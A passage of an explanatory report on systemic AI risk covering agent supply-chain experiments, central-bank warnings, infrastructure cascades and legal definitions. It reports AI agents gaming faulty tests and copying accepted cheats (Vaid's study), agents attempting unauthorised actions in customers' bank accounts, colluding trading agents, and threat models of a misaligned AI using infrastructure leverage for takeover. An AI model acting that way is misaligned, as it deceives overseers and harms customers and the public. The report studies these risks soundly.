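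*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Four agents each run one company in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers want about 12 units per period, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. The agents see only their own company's stock and cash but can post public messages. In half of the games, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods.

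With three small language models, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. At the supplier, the far end of the chain, it was 13 to 179 times. The agents often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game had no fixed cost per order to justify this. Most of their messages shared information about orders, stock or forecasts, but the swings in orders still grew.

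A standard textbook rule for keeping enough stock also produced swings without AI, with ratios of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier when there was no fire. A simpler rule, under which each company orders exactly what its customer ordered, kept the ratio near 1 except at the supplier during the fire. The swings had little effect on customers, since the AI-run retailers filled at least 94% of demand in every game. The losses fell mostly on the companies, whose total score was usually lower with AI agents than under either fixed rule. The experiment has no human players yet, so it can't show whether the agents were worse than people.

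For anyone testing such systems, the most important finding is how much the results changed when Amar repeated a game. In one case, the supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134 with the same model, instructions and customer demand, and no technical fault. Language models choose their answers partly at random, and the chain amplified small differences between early orders. The fire seemed to make the factory's swings about six times larger for this model in the second set of games, but it had made almost no difference in the first.

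Technical faults had also distorted the first results. When an AI model failed to answer, the software recorded an order of zero, as if the agent had chosen it. This happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions. Amar then corrected the records and recommended many more repetitions. If a company tests its purchasing agents only once, that test may happen to be one of the calm games.

None of the experiments described here connects one sector to another. Amar's companies cannot borrow, so no bank loses money when one of them runs short of cash, and Fu and colleagues' experiment with AI depositors includes no deliveries or power supply. A useful joint experiment would let lenders react to a manufacturer's late deliveries and let the manufacturer's purchasing agent react to a loss of credit. Researchers would need to repeat it many times to separate the effect of connecting the sectors from the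 kind of chance variation Amar found.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pass on ways of breaking rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The only way to pass was to write code to suit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

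Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. The record probably influenced agents both by suggesting that the team tolerated cheating and by showing them how to do it.

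Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

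This is a true cascade, unlike the sale of shares after a fake headline, where all agents reacted to the same outside information. But the network experiments used only one model, and models differ greatly. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheating also stopped after the first task, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

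The tasks were all programming problems, so the percentages don't apply directly to banks or ports. Still, agents in those businesses could learn from a shared record in a similar way. If a freight company's records showed that skipping a safety check got deliveries approved faster, other agents might skip it too. Vaid's results suggest that the company should not just reject the delivery but also remove the bad example from the record and explain the rule.

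### What central bankers fear and propose

Central bankers' warnings about AI agents mainly concern speed and similarity. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed several dangers in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). They included herd-like trading and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he was concerned about traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data.

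Barr shares the Bank of England's concern that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Agents might react to a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, and a run could take only minutes, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). The article also reports Barr saying that large banks have already found agents attempting unauthorised actions in customers' accounts. Reuters describes the milder problem that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent.

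Barr proposed that banks verify a customer's consent to specific actions, that technical controls limit what agents can do, and that agents follow both rules and values (金融界). The consent check could slow a bank run if customers had to approve each large transfer themselves, but it would do little if they could authorize their agents in advance to move money whenever a bank looked weak.

The warnings are based more on reasoning than on experience. The Federal Reserve reported in November that 87% of the contacts it surveyed considered AI a notable risk to the financial system. But the worries Reuters lists could all arise without an AI agent making a trade: cyberattacks, complicated borrowing for AI projects, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

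The Bank of England has gone furthest in discussing an emergency stop. It is studying herding by AI agents with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. They are considering circuit breakers and kill switches that would restrict or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash (信報財經新聞). In June, the Bank's Breeden said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Breeden also thought new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

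In July, Computer Weekly covered the Bank of England's interest in kill switches for AI trading (*Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or to one another (Business Quarter). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents might collude and could reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

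The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, has received similar advice. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers and changes to capital and liquidity requirements.

Danielsson (2024) proposes a more active role for the authorities. In the underlying mathematical model, AI makes crises faster and more severe, so officials who meet over a weekend may act too late. The proposals include giving the authorities their own AI systems, having those systems communicate directly with private ones, and making emergency lending start automatically. Automatic lending would have suited the solvent European power producers that ran short of cash in 2022. But it could also go to insolvent companies, and private AI systems might learn to take more risk because they could count on it.

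The experiments support a kill switch for trading if it works without the AI model, as the halts in Wang and Saxena's simulation did. Many firms may have to build one first. Wang and Saxena cite a survey that found 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures. A switch that stopped only AI agents could make a crash worse if those agents were the main buyers. Kohli's combination of varied rules and slower trades is less drastic and would rarely require an emergency stop.

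A kill switch works less well against a bank run. Customers who learn that their agents can no longer withdraw money may conclude that the bank is failing and try to withdraw it themselves. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, the successful arrangements took effect earlier and were voluntary, with enough depositors promising to keep their money in the bank before the others had a reason to withdraw theirs.

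## Is coupling between sectors the main driver of systemic AI risk?

Each of the experiments with AI agents covered a single sector, and in most of the real failures AI made none of the important decisions. The claim that coupling between sectors is the main driver of systemic AI risk therefore rests partly on general arguments, and whether those arguments succeed depends on what "main driver" means.

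### Three meanings of "main driver"

"Main driver" could mean whatever causes the largest expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It could also mean whatever could cause the worst outcomes, however unlikely, or the problem where prevention does the most good for its cost. The invented figures in this table show that the main driver can be different under each meaning.

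| | Outages at shared suppliers | Cascades between sectors | An AI system beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it happens | $10 billion | $300 billion | $20 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly expected loss that $1 billion of prevention removes | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

In this example, outages at shared suppliers cause the largest expected loss, an uncontrolled AI system could do the most damage, and reducing cascades between sectors is the best use of the money. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about the main driver may be ranking risks by different measures.

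Causes also overlap. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost eight companies $1.8 billion and their customers an estimated $7.3 billion. Preventing the attack would have saved the whole $9.1 billion, and a perfect barrier between the companies and their customers would have saved 80% of it. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, it makes little sense to ask whether the attack or the coupling was the bigger cause, but we can still ask which would have been cheaper to remove.

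### Expected loss: shared suppliers

Recent outages suggest that shared suppliers cause more loss than cascades between sectors. Most companies that stopped during the CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare outages did so because they used the failed service themselves, not because another company had stopped.

A shared failure can also start a cascade. *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem*, a warning from the Dutch security research group DIVD, describes how a cloud outage could shut down many energy-intensive plants at once if they came to depend on the same platform. The grid would suddenly have too much power, and in the worst case its protective equipment would disconnect one part after another.

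The Virginia data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2026 caused a sudden surplus of this kind, which neighbouring grids helped to absorb. A smaller or more isolated grid would be less able to absorb such a surplus.

Coupling can make a shared failure worse, but the failure still starts with the shared supplier. How much coupling adds to the expected loss depends on how often an outage reaches the grid. The CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare outages caused no blackout. If plants can keep running safely without the cloud, a cloud outage can't reach the grid.

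### Expected loss: records of past cascades

In *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2010) used news reports to test whether fears of long cascades are justified. They analysed the European events up to June 2009 in a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide. They found that fewer sectors drove the cascades than many models suggest, and that the reports hardly ever described two infrastructures disrupting each other.

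Several of the same researchers examined the consequences for governments in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011). They found that cascades were not rare, but that most stopped quickly. The failures followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications. This is good evidence against the idea that failures pass back and forth between networks, as they do in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues.

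Short cascades can cross sectors. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) report in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* that failures rarely reach services four or five steps away, yet most cascades affect several sectors. Energy and telecommunications companies supply nearly everyone directly, so a failure often needs only one step to reach another sector.

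In 2004, a broken water pipe in Rome flooded a major telecommunications site, cut its main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. The failure directly disrupted transport, finance and energy. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices had delays, and the power company ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its equipment. ACEA's loss of control could in principle have led to a blackout and more telecommunications failures, but the account by Stergiopoulos and colleagues lists neither.

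Their method also helps explain why distant effects are rare. They estimate the risk at the end of a chain by multiplying together the probabilities of all the steps, then multiplying the result by the damage at the last one. If a failure has a 30% chance of passing each step, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all four. For the fourth service to add as much to the expected loss as the first, its failure would have to do 37 times as much damage.

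Old records may be a poor guide to automated systems. If staff have less time to stop a failure and the chance that it passes each step rises from 30% to 60%, the same calculation gives a 13% chance that it passes all four, 16 times as high as before. The records that Luiijf and colleagues analysed end in 2009, long before companies began to use AI agents. People and spare capacity may have stopped many of the cascades in those records, and automation could remove some of that protection.

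News reports also give an incomplete record of cascades. Journalists are more likely to cover a blackout than a factory that loses a week of orders, and they may not know that one failure caused another. A count of events is also a poor measure of total losses. Suppose 999 cascades cost $20 million each and one costs $100 billion, roughly as much as the Texas outages of 2021. That one event causes five sixths of the total loss, even though most of the cascades stopped quickly.

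The Texas figure doesn't show that coupling is the main driver, because the cold caused most of the failures in both gas and electricity. On the available evidence, direct dependence on electricity and telecommunications could account for a large part of the expected loss and long chains of failures probably account for little of it, but no one has measured how AI changes either.

### The worst outcomes: networks that lose the ability to recover

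Helbing argued in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (*Nature*, 2013) that strong connections can make a system unstable even if everyone in it is skilled and does their job properly. He called the danger from coupling different kinds of systems, such as energy, food and finance, a "hyper-risk".

One of Helbing's simulations shows how a cascade can become harder to stop as it grows. The simulation has 2,500 nodes on a grid. In each step, a damaged node has an 8% chance of damaging each neighbour and a 40% chance of recovering, but it can recover only if there is enough money for the repair, which costs 80 units. Every healthy node earns one unit per step, so a fully healthy network can pay for about 31 repairs per step.

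Most nodes have four neighbours. With these settings, a damaged node damages at most about 0.8 others on average before it recovers, so small outbreaks tend to die out. As damage spreads, however, the network earns less and has more repairs to pay for. Once the money runs out, damaged nodes stay damaged and keep infecting others, so the failure spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that it is vital to stop a cascade at the very beginning, when it may not yet look threatening.

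This is a plausible reason to worry about simultaneous failures of power, communications and transport, since repair crews need all three. But the simulation models an epidemic with air travel, and Helbing chose its settings to illustrate an idea, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such a collapse is in an economy.

Helbing lists twelve drivers of instability and does not rank coupling between systems above other dangers. Only one of the twelve is specifically about trouble in one network affecting another. The others include competition, rapid innovation, badly timed reactions and the loss of reserves when people try to use every resource fully. Several of these could bring down a system with no links to any other.

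*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) takes a more quantitative approach, modeling risks from many domains as a network and examining how readily each one spreads, how long it persists and which risks most threaten the network's stability. A similar ranking of AI risks would address the disagreement directly, but it would need reasonable estimates of how often one risk triggers another.

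*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in interactions between AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and discusses seven factors that make them more likely. Two of these factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, come closest to coupling. The others include selection pressures, differences in what agents know, and problems of commitment and trust.

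These failures can happen without a link between sectors. Two self-driving cars can fail to coordinate at a junction, and trading algorithms can collude within one market, as they did in the experiments by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. The report therefore gives good reasons to worry about groups of agents, but much less support for the claim that links between sectors are the main problem.

### The worst outcomes: Bales's polycrisis

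The philosopher Adam Bales has set out a more complete path from interacting harms to disaster. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is concerned with existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would be one example and a permanent worldwide dictatorship another. The argument has three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power.
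- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be great enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. Rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problem is.

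Two disasters can do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone, even if neither causes the other. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 1,000 extra patients. An industrial accident injures 800 people, and an epidemic makes 800 others seriously ill. The hospitals can treat everyone if only one of these happens, but if both happen in the same week, 600 people go untreated. Bales gives the real example of Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

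Bales assumes that in the coming decades many people, companies and governments will share power, and that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools. Bales also assumes that AI will quickly become more capable and more widespread, but that no AI agents will have insatiable goals of the kind that could lead them to conquer the world. These assumptions describe the starting point, and Bales allows that a polycrisis could later lead to extreme concentration of power or a takeover by AI.

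Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. The article deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. It largely sets aside possibilities such as AI helping defenders more than attackers, or a dramatic accident leading to better rules. After the Texas outages, for example, a new law required power stations to prepare for the cold.

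The argument only tries to establish plausibility, so it can't show that one danger is greater than another. It also concerns links between harms rather than between sectors. Disinformation could make it harder to respond to unemployment even if banks, power companies and hauliers had no dealings with one another. Bales comes closest to the claim about sectors in remarking that AI might make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents, because a fault could bring down a whole interconnected system.

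### The worst outcomes: the record of recovery

Every real cascade examined so far ended in recovery. Spain had its power back in less than a day, Texas within about four days, and most of the companies that NotPetya disrupted were working again within weeks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that a disruption becomes an existential catastrophe only if it spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and society then fails to preserve or rebuild what it needs for a viable future. Each step needs its own evidence. A financial collapse or a failure of communications would not by itself threaten human survival, since people live in many places under different conditions and some could adapt.

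Past recoveries relied on help from places and systems that still worked. After its blackout, Spain had neighbours that still had electricity, and the companies that lost their data to NotPetya could buy new computers. Even with such help, recovery could be slow, as in Italy in 2003, when communications failures delayed the return of power. If AI systems made the decisions everywhere and few people could still do the work by hand, a failure across a continent might last much longer.

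However, a longer failure is not necessarily permanent. The claim that a severe disaster could become unrecoverable is based on simulations such as Helbing's and on general reasoning, not on any real case. Accidental cascades between sectors are therefore a weak candidate for the main cause of the very worst outcomes, unless something else keeps doing damage during the recovery.

### Rival drivers and how coupling could amplify them

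#### A misaligned AI system

A highly capable AI system that pursued harmful goals could be far more dangerous than a faulty trading program, because it would not stop when conditions returned to normal. It also would not depend on a chance series of accidents, since it could plan around obstacles and interfere with repairs. People have argued for decades about how likely such a system is, and the cascades that have happened so far are not evidence either way.

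Coupling between sectors would give more influence to an AI system attempting a takeover. A system that controlled part of the electricity supply could pressure every business that relies on it. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in a society already in a polycrisis, because AI systems might already hold a lot of power and people would be worse at agreeing on a response. Looser coupling could limit the damage and give people more time to respond, but it would not change the system's goals.

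#### Deliberate attack

Attackers can do more damage than accidents because they can choose where to strike. In simulations of Ecuador's economy by Fialkowski and colleagues, two firms chosen at random rarely did much more damage together than separately, but a targeted search found pairs that could stop most of the country's production. Accidents are more like the random choice, but a well-informed attacker could search for the most damaging pairs.

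The model probably exaggerates the losses, and an attacker would need detailed records of which firms trade with each other. But the comparison shows how attack and coupling multiply each other's effects. Rare combinations that hardly matter for accidental failures could matter a great deal if an attacker looks for them.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, basic security at each organisation may be a better use of money than new barriers between sectors.

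Thapa and colleagues also treat coupling as one problem among several. Their survey of AI security risks to critical infrastructure has five dimensions: spread between systems; new abilities for attackers and defenders; ways to break in through data, models and suppliers; the loss of effective control by people or technical safeguards; and organisations' limited capacity to respond. They treat all five as interacting and don't rank them.

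#### Slow loss of human control

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer withstand a shock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process, gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and government respond less to what people want as AI replaces the people they depend on.

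Bales describes how competition could lead people to hand most important decisions to AI, because organisations that did so would outcompete those that didn't. The AI might pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, even when they are poor substitutes for human wellbeing. People would find it hard to turn back, because any group that did so alone would fall behind.

A society that loses control gradually, over 30 years, has plenty of time to react, but it may lose the ability or the will to do so. This kind of failure has little to do with tight coupling in Perrow's sense, and a barrier that stops a cascade within seconds would not help.

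Coupling between businesses could still amplify the risk by speeding up the spread of dependence on AI and then spreading the harm when AI fails. Suppose shippers' AI agents accept the best freight quote they receive within two seconds. A haulier whose staff take ten minutes to prepare a quote would lose the work, so it would have to automate too, even if its managers preferred not to. Once its staff had lost the skill of pricing loads, a software failure would do more damage.

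### Where to intervene: links that no regulator covers

Coupling between sectors could be the best place to intervene even if other drivers of systemic risk cause more damage, because people have neglected it. Stergiopoulos and colleagues observe that infrastructure owners usually assess the risks to their own organisation. They may know or care little about threats that come through another company's infrastructure. Helbing writes that modern governance can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody is accountable.

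Several of the real failures fit this description. For example, Texas had no single operator for gas and electricity, and NERC had no direct authority over Virginia's data centres.

Neglected problems sometimes have cheap solutions. Listing more Texas gas facilities as critical before February 2021, so that utilities spared them from power cuts, would have cost very little. It would have prevented only a small part of the damage, but the damage totaled at least $80 billion, so preventing even 1% of it would have saved at least $800 million.

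Van Eeten and colleagues, by contrast, think the rarity of long cascades in their records weakens the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. This is a good objection to giving a regulator broad powers over every sector, but it is less convincing against rules for particular links. If failures follow only a few well-known paths, governments can concentrate on those.

### Where to intervene: useful links

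Cutting links could do more harm than good, as the isolation of the Texas grid did in 2021. Links between sectors can also help, not just those between power grids. After the NotPetya cyberattack, bank credit helped business customers that had lost deliveries to keep investing and employing people, so finance absorbed some of the disruption from logistics.

In another of Helbing's simulations, 50 agents could cooperate with or exploit their neighbours. Adding links led more agents to cooperate at first, but cooperation broke down once the network became too dense. This was a simple game, so we can't infer from it how many links real sectors should have.

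A safer approach is to keep the links and limit what they can transmit in an emergency. Helbing suggests building in weak points that, like fuses, break first, and putting them where the damage will be small. Backups should work on different principles from the main system, so that the same fault doesn't stop both. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system can access and change, providing a way to undo its actions, and requiring human approval for some of them. These measures also protect against attacks and misaligned AI systems, so they appeal to people who disagree about the main driver of systemic risk.

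### What the law calls systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" mainly in terms of powerful models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) analyses the definition, which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a level the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that companies build with the model.

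The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 names four specific systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cascades between sectors are not on the list, but the Code treats speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal as features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

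The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the EU's Code. It counts effects on jobs and on human autonomy as systemic risks. It classes cyberattacks and weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, so some risks that are systemic under the Code fall outside its systemic category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar division and lists cascading infrastructure failures as a systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the loss of reliable information.

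| | What "systemic risk" refers to | Place of cascades between sectors |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial law | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy | Included if they begin in finance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models | No separate category |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Effects of AI on society, such as those on jobs and autonomy | No separate category |
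| Grey and Segerie | Harm from the way AI becomes part of larger systems | One risk among several |

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is wrong to assess systemic risk from the properties of a single model. In finance, researchers usually study how institutions affect one another. The Act may therefore overlook a smaller AI system on which critical infrastructure depends. If 30 electricity companies used the same small program to forecast demand, for example, one error could make all their forecasts wrong on the same morning. But the program is not a general-purpose model and would not come near the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

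They also point out that the definition depends on which models are currently the most advanced. A model can lose that status when better ones appear, even if companies use it as before and the danger is unchanged. The reference to the EU market fits poorly with harms that aren't mainly economic. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the strictest duties to large models, such as sparing small companies, but think the Act should state this limit separately from its definition of risk.

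Their criticism supports a broader view of systemic risk but not the claim that coupling between sectors is its main driver. They propose four levels at which systemic risk can arise: one widely used model, several models that fail in similar ways, AI within an online platform, and AI within an institution such as a police force. The first two are mostly common-cause failures. Their four criteria for calling a risk systemic are the scale of the damage, harm to groups as a whole, difficulty of reversal, and complexity, which includes cascades. The cases they examine in detail are discrimination, false information and environmental damage.

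### Stress tests that cover more than one sector

A stress test estimates how much damage a particular shock would do. The Hungarian study by Fialkowski and colleagues covers more than one sector, tracing the effects of a pandemic from firms through their supply chains to banks. Coupling through supply chains added substantially to the banks' losses, but less than the original shock did. The Bank of England's scenario of a collapse in AI share prices also goes beyond finance, estimating the effect on the whole UK economy. Neither test includes a power cut or decisions by AI agents.

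Regulators could compare the possible drivers by simulating a day without a major cloud provider and letting the banks, power companies and hauliers that use it react to one another. They could repeat the simulation with the links between sectors blocked, and again with the links restored but the companies spread across several providers. Suppose the loss is €10 billion in the original run, €7 billion without the links and €4 billion with several providers. If both changes cost the same, spreading companies across providers would be the better investment. The result could be different for a power cut or a cyberattack, so regulators would need to test several shocks before drawing a general conclusion.
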